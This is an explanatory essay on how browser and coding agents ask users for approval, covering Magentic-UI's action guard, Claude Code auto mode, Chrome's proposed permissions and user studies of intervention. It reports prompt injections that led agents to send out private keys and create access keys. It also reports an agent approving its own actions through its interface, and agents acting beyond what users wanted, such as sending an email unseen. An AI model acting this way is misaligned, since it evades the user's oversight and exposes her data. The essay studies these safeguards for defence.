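If an agent makes a refundable booking by mistake, the user has to cancel before a deadline, and the refund may arrive a week later, minus a fee. Whether she can undo the booking therefore depends on how soon she notices the mistake, and on terms that the agent has to read correctly.

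Giving a website access to another of the user's accounts, such as her email, is probably the action most easily mistaken for a reversible one. She can withdraw the access in her settings, but that doesn't delete any copies the website may have made of her messages. Similarly, if a form saves each field as the agent fills it in, the website may keep the text even if the agent deletes it before submitting.

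Whether the user asked for an action matters as well as whether it can be undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes grading sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on two scales. One measured the severity of the harm, from a fully reversible change to a file up to irreversible damage to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This distinction makes sense for browsing too, since the employee would probably be more annoyed by a monthly pass she never wanted, even if she can cancel it, than by a $12 payment that she requested but can't easily undo.

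### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI decides when to ask with a component called the action guard, which checks each action before the agent can perform it. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the developers label every type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. If the label is "always", the software asks the user to approve or reject the action. If it is "never", the action runs immediately. If it is "maybe", a separate language model judges whether the user has to approve. In the shuttle booking, this might look as follows:

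| Proposed action | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll down the timetable | Never irreversible | The action runs |
| Click on the 8:30 | Maybe irreversible | The judge probably lets it run |
| Click on "Pay" | Maybe irreversible | The judge should have the software ask the employee |
| Upload a copy of her staff pass | Always irreversible | The software asks her without consulting the judge |

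The labels make the system efficient and predictable at the extremes. Uploading a file always requires approval, whatever a language model concludes, and scrolling never does. But the payment, the most consequential step, is labeled "maybe" because the software treats it like any other click, so whether the employee gets to approve it depends on the judge.

Developers can make the judge more cautious, but it will then request approval for more harmless clicks, such as adding an item to a cart. Users who don't trust the judge can set Magentic-UI to require approval for every action. That would be reasonable for a short task on a sensitive website, but too tedious for a long task.

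Magentic-UI also lets the user list the websites that the agent may visit freely. Before the agent visits any other site, the software asks the user for approval and shows her the exact address, the page's title and the reason for the visit. Like Nova Act's list of permitted addresses, this helps protect against a fake copy of the shuttle site, but here the user has to make the decision. The address is the most useful of the three details, because an attacker chooses the fake page's title and may have already misled the agent that gives the reason.

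### The 24 attack scenarios

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with 24 attack scenarios they wrote themselves. Some were direct requests for risky actions, such as reading the private keys that open connections to other computers. Others used tricks that also work on people, including a fake Chrome update and a website that demanded far too much access to an account. The rest used prompt injections, such as a page with hidden instructions for any model that summarised it.

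With the normal settings, none of the attacks worked. The software asked the user before risky actions or showed her a new plan to approve. Even if she had said yes, the agent couldn't have reached the sensitive data, because it worked in an isolated container and a browser without her logins.

The researchers then turned off the safeguards in a development version running on GPT-4o. The model still recognized the tricks meant for people. The prompt injections worked better after the researchers varied the wording. These injections got the agent to send out private keys, create a lasting access key on the code-hosting site GitHub, and search email for login codes.

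These results are good evidence that an agent of that period needed protection outside the model. They are much weaker evidence for approvals in particular, because the researchers turned off the action guard, the isolation and the other safeguards together. The container and the empty browser might have stopped most of the attacks even if the agent had never asked the user for approval.

The tests also counted it as a success when the software asked the user for approval, but no real user was there to answer. If a user had approved the action without reading it, only the isolation would have protected her. The tests also covered only 24 scenarios, which weren't a random sample of attacks. Even if they had been, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 12%.

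### Approvals that the user never gave

In one of the successful attacks, the agent logged in to Magentic-UI's own web interface and approved its own actions. An approval button therefore gives little protection if the agent can press it. The simplest safeguard is to stop the agent from opening the interface, for instance by blocking the interface's address in the agent's browser.

An attacker can also try to convince the agent that somebody has already approved an action. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) find that such claims can mislead agents, for example when an email claims that the department head has approved a refund. They argue that no fixed rule can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. For example, an agent that ignores all such emails will also ignore one about a refund that the department head really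 did approve.

The software can largely avoid this problem for the user's approvals by accepting them only through its own button. A line on the shuttle site stating that "the passenger has already agreed to the premium fare" then has no effect on the payment, even if it misleads the model. This is harder when the approval has to come from someone else, such as a manager who replies by email, because the company would have to give the manager a button too.

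### What providers ask about

According to Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025), Google's agent in Chrome needs the user's consent before it opens sites with banking or medical information, signs in with the password manager, makes a purchase or sends a message. The Decoder reports that it must also ask before posting on social media. Consent to a purchase approves a specific action, but consent to open a bank's website is permission in advance, since the user doesn't yet know what the agent will do there.

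It is less clear who makes the last click in a purchase. Jacobs writes that auto browse fills in the order form and stops before the final checkout. The Decoder describes a confirmation, after which the agent could presumably complete the order, but 9to5Google reported that the user presses the buy button. This matters if the page changes at the last moment, because a user who presses the button herself at least has the page in front of her.

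OpenAI's cloud browser asks for approval before opening new websites or making payments, whereas Anthropic has moved away from asking. Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code by default no longer asks individual subscribers and teams to approve each action. Instead, it uses "auto mode", in which a model checks the actions and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps. The announcement doesn't name them, so it's uncertain whether they include Anthropic's browser extension.

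| System | When the user has to decide | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | New websites, payments, other consequential actions | Allow websites permanently |
| Chrome's auto browse | Banking and medical sites, saved passwords, purchases, messages, posts | Withdraw the permission to use saved passwords |
| Claude Code in auto mode | When Claude asks after a block, or after repeated blocks | Return to manual approval, or turn off the checks |
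| Magentic-UI (Microsoft's research prototype) | Plans, websites outside the list, actions that the guard selects | Extend the list, or approve every action |

In auto mode, Claude Code blocks some actions even if the user approves them, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Companies can add their own rules. A user who wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This protects people from approving something they would regret, but it would be hard to apply to a general browser agent, since ordinary tasks like booking a shuttle involve sending personal details to outside websites.

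Companies that manage their employees' browsers can also limit agents. Google Cloud describes Chrome controls that stop an agent from opening or exporting data the employee isn't authorised to use.

### Chrome's proposed permissions

Google's engineers have also proposed that the browser itself should limit what agents may do. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that they announced a prototype in November. It would extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that programs use to control browsers. Agent developers can already build limits into their own software, but some may not.

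Under the proposal, an agent would start with few permissions and request more. Access to a website would be separate from permission to click or type there, so the employee could let an agent only read the timetable. She could withdraw a permission or interrupt the agent during a task, and Chrome could mark the tabs the agent controls.

The main advantage is that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* explains that the browser would block a forbidden action even if the agent judged it to be permitted. A prompt injection could still change what the agent tries to do without changing the browser's limits.

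A good reason to put the limit there is that the way language models work makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself," according to Chrome's security guidance for developers, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*.

However, the proposal has a gap. Infobae points out that permission to click may cover a button that deletes something as well as one that opens the next page. If the employee blocks the external site where the shuttle company takes payments, the agent can choose a seat but not pay. But if the company takes payments on its own site, she can only prevent the payment by forbidding clicks, which also stops the agent from choosing a seat. She would still need the agent to ask for her approval before the payment click.

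Google hasn't said whether or when the permissions will come to Chrome. The engineers also haven't settled how users would grant them or how fine-grained they would be. They hope the protocol will eventually include the permissions, which would let other browsers adopt them.

### Approving without reading

Frequent requests can make people approve everything. The best figures come from coding, where an agent may ask dozens of times a day for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's August figure was 97%.

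A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. To find out whether people read the requests, someone has to insert a command that they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which part of their behaviour was being measured. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that the check had allowed.

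They also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands with practice, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with people learning that the right answer is nearly always yes.

Many Claude Code users have turned off approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

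The 13.6% may not apply directly to browser agents. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them. Commands can also be hard to understand, while nearly everyone understands "Pay $120 to this company". And Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without asking. But browser users have even less reason than programmers to expect danger in a request, and the decline over a session probably has little to do with code. I expect people to catch more wrong payments than dangerous commands, but not to catch most of them by the fiftieth request.

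### An automatic check instead of the user

Auto mode first lets through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file. A model then makes a quick yes-or-no decision about each remaining action, erring towards blocking, and reconsiders any it flags more carefully. When the model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends if there is no one to ask.

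The model that makes these decisions receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the model to approve a bad action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. According to Anthropic, including this text also made the model worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

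In an earlier test with 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. If the same rate applied to a booking with 50 actions, about 18% of bookings would include at least one unnecessary block, which is far more bearable than 50 requests for approval per booking.

The second look also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The complete check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A browser agent could make the same error by treating the employee's request to "sort out my commute" as approval to buy a monthly pass.

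Anthropic acknowledges that the check would make things worse for someone who reads every request carefully. The tester study used typical users as its comparison, and a careful person on a short task may well do better.

Such a check would also be harder to build for a browser. A command contains most of the information needed to predict its effect, but a click may be only a position on the screen. The check needs the page's content to distinguish a "Pay" button from a "Next" button, and an attacker may have written that content. A developer could give the check only the button's label, the web address and the price, which leaves an attacker less room to insert instructions.

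Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run one test that did include browsing. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using browser tools it had built. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent with a comparable automatic review.

The check can account for little of this result, because the Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average without it. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. The results show that recent models resist these attacks much better than GPT-4o did in Magentic-UI, but they don't show that a browser agent can do without approvals, because an agent can still make mistakes such as booking the wrong day when no one is attacking it.

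### Fewer requests, whole plans and a third answer

The chance that an approval step stops a dangerous action is a × r, where a is the chance that the software requests approval for the action and r is the chance that the user then rejects it. If the software requests approval for every action but the user rejects only 10% of the dangerous ones, the approval step stops 10% of dangerous actions. If the software requests approval for only 80% of dangerous actions, but makes few enough requests overall that the user rejects half of the dangerous ones, the approval step stops 40%.

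These numbers are invented, but they show why asking for approval less often can be safer. Asking less often won't be enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests also have to be easy to judge, which is another reason to show the price and the day instead of a general warning.

Having the user approve a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they would like a different one. For the shuttle, the employee could approve "book a morning shuttle on Friday for $12 or less", and the software would have to ask her again only if the agent was about to exceed the limit.

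A plan is less precise than the actions that follow from it. Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more within a step than the plan described. For example, "choose a shuttle" might include creating an account and accepting a newsletter. The software can enforce the price limit and the list of websites, but it can't enforce "choose a suitable shuttle" without another model to interpret it. A separate approval for the payment therefore still makes sense.

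Some participants in the Magentic-UI study felt that the software used plans too much. When they requested a change, it asked them to approve the revised plan. It could have skipped this approval if their change was the only difference from the old plan.

Four of the twelve also wanted a third option besides yes and no. If the agent proposes to pay for the 8:00 and the employee wants the 8:30, approving the payment buys the wrong ticket. If she refuses, the agent can't tell whether she objects to the time, the price or the whole booking, and it might come back with a cheaper seat on the 8:00. With a text field next to the two buttons, she could write "not this one, take the 8:30". The software should treat this as a refusal of the current payment and a change to the task, and ask for approval again when the payment for the 8:30 is ready.

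## When people step in and which steps they keep

An employee booking a shuttle might take over the browser because the agent has picked Thursday instead of Friday, because it can't open the drop-down menu of stops, or because she wants to choose her own seat. A log of the session would look the same in all three cases, with the agent's clicks stopping and hers starting. A better agent would pick the right day and open the menu, but she might still want to choose the seat. To predict how often people will take over as agents improve, researchers therefore have to find out why people take over now.

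### Errors, obstacles and wishes

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 20 people of why they had stepped in while working with a browser agent. Many did so because the agent was wrong. For example, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or it repeated a useless action until somebody did a few steps for it. In other cases the agent couldn't do the step at all, often because of a drop-down menu, a changing layout or a CAPTCHA.

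Some participants interviewed about Magentic-UI wanted to do a step themselves. Some took over the browser because this let them express what they wanted more easily, and one was curious and looked up something outside the task. Mozannar and colleagues note that a better model could remove the interventions caused by errors and delays, but not these.

In practice the reasons overlap. Some people asked Guo's agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned the brand they wanted only after they saw what it was doing. The agent hadn't made a mistake, since it couldn't follow a preference they hadn't expressed. An agent could ask about the brand or remember it from last time, but people will still have to make some corrections of this kind.

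An agent may also be unable to do a step for reasons unrelated to its skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, interviewed a product manager who pointed out that some payments require a scan of the user's face, which an agent can't get past by clicking more accurately. Obstacles caused by clumsiness should therefore fade as agents improve, but those that websites set up on purpose may remain.

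Fear of errors can look like a wish for control. Some of Guo's participants stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly in tasks they had already needed to repeat. They would probably do this less with a more reliable agent. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each reason occurred, so we can't tell from their data how many of the interventions would be unnecessary with a current agent.

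### The CowCorpus recordings

The explanations come from CowCorpus, a collection of 400 recorded browser tasks. Each of the 20 participants did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choice. The assigned tasks came from Mind2Web, a benchmark of everyday tasks on real websites. They included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and checking the trade-in value of a video game.

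Participants used CowPilot, a Chrome extension that highlights each action on the page before the agent performs it. They could let the agent go ahead, pause it or act themselves. The agent ran on GPT-4o. One participant asked it to create a meeting on Monday, 17 March, and that date fell on a Monday in 2025. The recordings are therefore probably from early that year and show people supervising a much weaker agent than today's.

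The participants were between 20 and 30 years old, and nearly all used AI several times a day. They could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the messiest sessions, where people had the most reason to intervene.

On average, a set task took 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps, while a task the participant chose took 6.1 agent steps and 0.9 human steps. People therefore did about 18% of the steps in set tasks and 13% in tasks they chose. They may have left more to the agent in the chosen tasks because these were easier. About 58% of the chosen tasks only involved looking something up, and fewer than 5% involved products or services, such as shopping or booking a flight.

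The paper gives two very different totals for human steps. The text reports 1,476, but with 200 tasks of each kind, the per-task averages imply 200 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.9 = 500. The gap is too large to come from rounding, and the appendix doesn't explain it. Discarded attempts don't explain it either, because they would have added agent steps too, and the two totals for agent steps nearly agree, at 2,748 in the text and about 2,640 from the averages.

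People did 35% of all steps according to the totals in the text, but only 16% according to the averages. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper also reports that human steps amounted to 22% of agent steps in set tasks and 16% in free ones. The averages roughly fit those ratios, while the totals would put human steps at 54% of agent steps. The totals may include every scroll and keystroke as a step, but that is a guess.

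### Four measures of intervention

Guo and colleagues describe each participant's behaviour with four numbers. They count an unbroken run of human actions as one intervention event, or takeover. Suppose the shuttle booking takes ten actions. The employee does the fourth and fifth to choose a seat, hands back control, and then clicks "Pay" as the tenth, which makes two takeovers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the shuttle booking |
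|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Takeovers divided by all actions | 2 / 10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human actions divided by agent actions | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average place of the human actions, from near 0 (start) to 1 (end) | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Share of takeovers after which the agent acts again | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |

The researchers pool all of a participant's tasks before dividing to get the overall scores. Frequency and intensity can differ a lot. Someone who takes over once to fill in a 20-field form has a low frequency and a high intensity, while someone who repeatedly corrects single clicks could have the same intensity but a much higher frequency.

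The handback rate can be misleading for the steps people most want to keep. The employee's second takeover counts as a failure to hand back control, although the agent had nothing left to do. If she had taken over only for the payment, her handback rate would have been 0, the same as for someone who lost patience and finished the booking alone.

The measures also leave out everything a person does without acting on the page. If the employee pauses the agent, reads the price and lets it continue, she has supervised it carefully, but all four measures would be the same if she had left the room.

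### Four styles from twenty people

The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by these measures. People in the hands-off group rarely intervened and let the agent finish most tasks. Those in the hands-on group intervened often, did many steps themselves and regularly passed control back and forth, usually late in the task.

The collaborative group stepped in selectively and earlier, and nearly always handed control back. In the shuttle booking, such a user might correct the date at the start and then leave the rest to the agent. The takeover group also intervened rarely, but it did so late and tended to keep control until the end.

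There is little evidence that people really fall into these four types, though the descriptions are easy to recognise and so attractive to a designer who wants to adapt an agent to its user. The researchers used k-means, a method that divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to their group's average. They chose four groups, and k-means would have returned four even if people varied smoothly from one extreme to the other.

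The 20 participants average five per group, and some groups may have fewer. The paper mentions 131 recorded steps for the takeover group, 11 of them interventions. An average participant produced about 132 agent steps over 20 tasks, so if the count of 131 is complete, the takeover group's data amounts to roughly one person's worth.

The paper first says that members of the hands-off group rarely intervened, but later leaves them out of an experiment because they never intervened. Without a takeover, the formulas for position and handback rate divide zero by zero. The researchers must have substituted some number, and that choice could have helped separate the hands-off group from the others.

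Guo and colleagues call the groups stable and the patterns consistent across tasks, but they give no figures for this. They could check it with their existing data by grouping people once using the set tasks and once using the free ones, to see whether the same people end up together. Everybody did the same ten set tasks, which makes participants easier to compare, but GPT-4o doesn't behave identically each time, so a participant may look hands-on because the agent happened to make more mistakes in their sessions.

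A more basic doubt is whether a person has a consistent style at all. The employee may leave a timetable search entirely to the agent but insist on clicking "Pay" herself. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when people of each style will step in, but a model given only her style would predict similar behaviour in both cases.

### Payments, emails and passwords

In the Magentic-UI interviews, four of the twelve participants named payments as a step that should require approval. One also mentioned sending emails, and another mentioned subscriptions. Two participants wanted more approvals than strictly necessary so that they wouldn't miss an important decision. Six wanted fewer, and saw no need for approval before adding an item to a cart.

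The five participants also disagreed about passwords, so no single default would have suited them all. Two liked the convenience of an agent that knows their passwords, and two wanted full control. The fifth, who wanted a mixture, was uneasy about giving the agent even a zip code but said that family members who keep forgetting their passwords would want the agent to fill them in.

Nine participants imagined using the agent to gather information and then making the final decision themselves. This fits the wish to approve payments, since paying puts the decision into effect. One participant didn't want to use such agents at all because of the loss of control.

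These are small numbers from open interviews, where people mention what occurs to them. Only one participant brought up emails, but the other eleven may also want to see them before an agent sends them. The twelve also appear to be the same people as in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, because both papers describe nearly identical tasks and quote some of the same remarks, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

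In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) separately tested the point about emails by having 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five tasks. OpenClaw works with more than a browser, but the steps resemble those on websites. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
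|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to hand in | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on both measures. OpenClaw sent it without showing a preview, and all 20 students objected. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought a person should review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission.

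Better writing wouldn't fully remove this regret, so the email task is a good example of a step that people want to keep however skilled the agent is. Some of the missing trust could still reflect a weaker result. The students rated the success of the email task at 3.70, the lowest of the five, while the others scored between 4.30 and 4.80.

The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Their main evidence is the last task, in which few students wanted the agent to ask first, even though a mistake could mean handing in the wrong assignment. But in that task the agent only recommended a file and didn't submit it. The comparison shows that students treat advice differently from action, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show which property of the action worried the students.

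Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. The file was harmless and easy to delete. People may object to an action simply because they didn't expect it, and then a notice could be enough. For the shuttle booking, the employee might want to approve the payment but only be notified of the calendar entry.

### Tasks that people never hand over

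The surest way for people to keep a step is to do the whole task themselves. Recordings of agent use don't capture these decisions, because tasks that people do alone don't appear in the agent's log.

Zhang and colleagues found examples in 14 interviews and 221 Reddit posts about agents that operate websites and apps. The product manager who mentioned face scans also reported choosing not to use an agent at all when sensitive business documents were involved. A Reddit user warned that information for a company's annual report might leak if an agent processed it. Taking over for the sensitive part wouldn't have solved this problem, since the agent could already have read the documents by then.

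Others let the agent work but limited what it could reach. A doctoral student used a second device, and a faculty member recommended confining the agent to one folder. The product manager also used a Xiaomi phone feature that gives apps blank data instead of the user's own. These precautions take some effort to set up, but they don't require the user to watch every task.

Several people wanted to keep control only at certain points. A software engineer said agents should clearly display the current situation and wait for a person's confirmation before all sensitive operations. The engineer also proposed a maximum for payments and objected to agents that ask constantly. Another interviewee said agents should never collect payment passwords.

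People can also choose not to delegate because supervising the agent is too much trouble. One Reddit user didn't try a task that would have required verification. An interviewee found it a hassle to solve a CAPTCHA for every ticket booking. A company that saw only that these users didn't delegate bookings might wrongly conclude that they wanted to make the bookings themselves.

The study doesn't show how common any of this is. The researchers looked for bad experiences, selecting posts about mistakes and interviewing people who had used agents. Only two of the 14 interviewees were women, and most worked or studied in technical fields. The agents dated from early 2025 or before, so some users who avoided them because of slow or wrong results may have since changed their minds. Worry about confidential documents depends less on the agent's skill, and a company's rules may decide whether an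 agent can handle them.

### A survey of 45 tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that directly asked 289 adults in the United States how much they would delegate. The survey ran between April and July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area.

Its main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely. Respondents who accepted this premise had no reason to limit the AI's share because of errors or obstacles, so the question comes close to isolating the wish to do something oneself. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in only 15% of cases and "none" in 16%, with most answers in between.

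The researchers scored the answers from 0 for "none" to 4 for "the entire amount". Travel had the highest average at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Work tasks averaged 1.96 and physical health 1.95, and mental health had the lowest average.

| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
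| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People disagreed about automating finance more than its average suggests. Finance had the second-highest share of people who wanted no automation and the third-highest share who wanted complete automation. A bank that offered only one level of delegation would disappoint many customers, whichever level it chose.

The answers probably still reflect doubts about the agent, despite the wording of the question. Wheeler and colleagues estimated how each of several attitudes related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other attitudes constant. Each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more desired automation. Each additional point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. From one end of the scale to the other, the difference is about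 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 for worry about fulfilment.

If trust here mostly means confidence in the agent's skill, much of the reluctance should fade as agents improve. But people may also distrust an agent because it belongs to a company with its own interests, or because they don't know where their data goes, and better performance wouldn't address either concern. The survey also can't establish whether trust makes people more willing to delegate, since people who like delegating may come to trust agents more.

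Concern about privacy had almost no relation to how much automation people wanted once the researchers adjusted for the other attitudes. Privacy may still matter, because an analysis that holds trust constant hides any effect privacy has by making people trust an agent less. People were most concerned about privacy in mental health and finance.

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. About 66% of their usable answers asked for help or suggestions, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and some asked for both. For scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the AI to do it. One person wanted it to find and coordinate the times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

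Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. Yet people explicitly asked to review, approve or decide something in only 8.8% of the answers. Perhaps they took the final say for granted, or perhaps they think about it only when an agent is about to act. The students who used OpenClaw saw an email go out, and all noticed the missing preview.

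The survey also asked about whole tasks rather than single steps. Someone who wanted AI to do "a lot" of a travel booking might have meant everything except the payment, or everything except the choice of hotel. All respondents had used AI before, and 62% viewed it favourably, so the general public may well want to delegate less.

### What people say and what they do

At first sight, people seem to give agents more freedom than they say they want. In CowCorpus, users left most steps to the agent, and many Claude Code users have written rules that approve almost anything. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, finds that a growing share of users delegate tasks that would take an experienced person more than a day.

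Most of this is consistent with what people say they want. Someone can let an agent look up a Honda's price without interrupting it and still insist on approving a payment, and CowCorpus contains too few purchases to show how people handle payments. Handing over a long programming task also differs from giving an agent control of a bank account, because a programmer can often inspect the result before using it.

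The approval rules in Claude Code are harder to reconcile with a wish for control. They suggest that people who value being asked still tire of it. People answering a survey don't have their work interrupted by each approval request. If browser users behave the same way, surveys will overstate how many requests they tolerate.

Users can also ask an agent to take a step and then wish they had kept it themselves. The student who clearly told OpenClaw to send the email regretted it minutes later. A product that treats such an instruction as full permission follows the user's words but may still do something she didn't want. The employee who types "book the 8:30" has asked for a payment without having seen the price.

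None of these studies observed people for weeks with their own money and accounts at risk. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account, and the survey described imaginary agents. To learn which steps people keep, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, record what they approve and take over, and ask which tasks they did without the agent. They would also need to ask why, since an employee who still picks her own seat after six months may enjoy choosing it, or may distrust the agent because it once picked a bad one.

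## When the agent should stop and ask

An agent that works unwatched has to recognise when to call its user back. The employee booking a shuttle may care about her seat, the departure time and the fare, but she doesn't want to be asked about each one on every trip. If the agent asks too little, it will make choices she would have made differently, but too many questions will teach her to answer without reading them.

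### Horvitz's two thresholds

Designers of office software faced this problem in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes programs in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed the email its user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted an appointment in her calendar. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or opened the calendar with the appointment filled in.

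LookOut picked the option with the highest expected value, which Horvitz calls expected utility. If P is the probability that the user wants the appointment, each option is worth

P × (value if she wants it) + (1 − P) × (value if she doesn't)

Here is an example with invented values between 0 and 1:

| Option | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.6 |
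| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if P is below 0.29, ask if P is between 0.29 and 0.86, and create the appointment if P is above 0.86.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment on the screen is more annoying when the user is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts at those times. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

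Horvitz also counted bad timing as a drawback of interrupting the user. He measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and LookOut waited about that long before offering help. If the user ignored its question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

### A rule for asking

A browser agent already has a task, so doing nothing is rarely an option, and only the threshold between asking and acting matters. Four quantities are enough to describe that threshold: the probability p that the agent's own choice is wrong, the loss L that a wrong choice causes, the probability q that asking corrects a wrong choice, and the time and attention c that each interruption takes from the user.

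If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user always pays c, and a wrong choice survives with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

p × L × q > c

The left side is the value of the question. The table compares some invented cases in which an interruption costs $0.50.

| Choice | p | L | q | Value of asking | Ask? |
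|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour of a drink | 0.5 | $1 | 0.9 | $0.45 | No |
| Ticket that the user can't return | 0.05 | $200 | 0.9 | $9.00 | Yes |
| The same ticket, but the user barely reads the question | 0.05 | $200 | 0.04 | $0.40 | No |

The agent should ask about the ticket, even though it is ten times as likely to get the flavour wrong. In the last row, asking is no longer worthwhile because the user has got used to clicking "yes". The break-even point is q = 0.05, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers still rejected dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. This doesn't mean that the agent should buy the ticket without asking, because the expected loss is still $10. The user needs some other protection from it, such as a spending limit or a final click that she makes herself.

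Each question can also lower q for later questions. If asking about the drink lowers q for the ticket question by one percentage point, that costs the user another $0.10, which should be counted in c.

People sometimes give bad answers, so asking can turn a right choice into a wrong one, which the rule assumes never happens. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work for simulated users with different personalities, found that 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

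To allow for this, let h be the chance that an answer spoils a correct choice. The value of asking then falls by (1 − p) × h × L. For the ticket, even h = 0.02 reduces the $9 by $3.80, because the agent is usually right and so there is usually a correct choice to spoil. The agent can reduce h by showing the user what it has found, for example by asking "The site only has data for 2024. Should I use it?"

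Some requests also fall outside the rule because the agent has no right to make the choice, however good its guess. The phone agent described in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has two separate actions for this reason. One is to collect the missing details in a single question and then continue. The other is to stop at the critical screen and hand control to the user, because the next step, such as a payment or a deletion, has a consequence that only the user may accept. An agent that is 99.9% sure which ticket the user wants would skip the question but should still stop before the payment.

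### How well an agent can estimate p and L

LookOut only had to recognise emails about appointments, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A browser agent faces new kinds of choices on nearly every site, and nobody has labelled that many examples of each kind.

A simple substitute is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores the user's request before each action. It should choose 0 if the request settles every detail and 0.5 if the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask the user.

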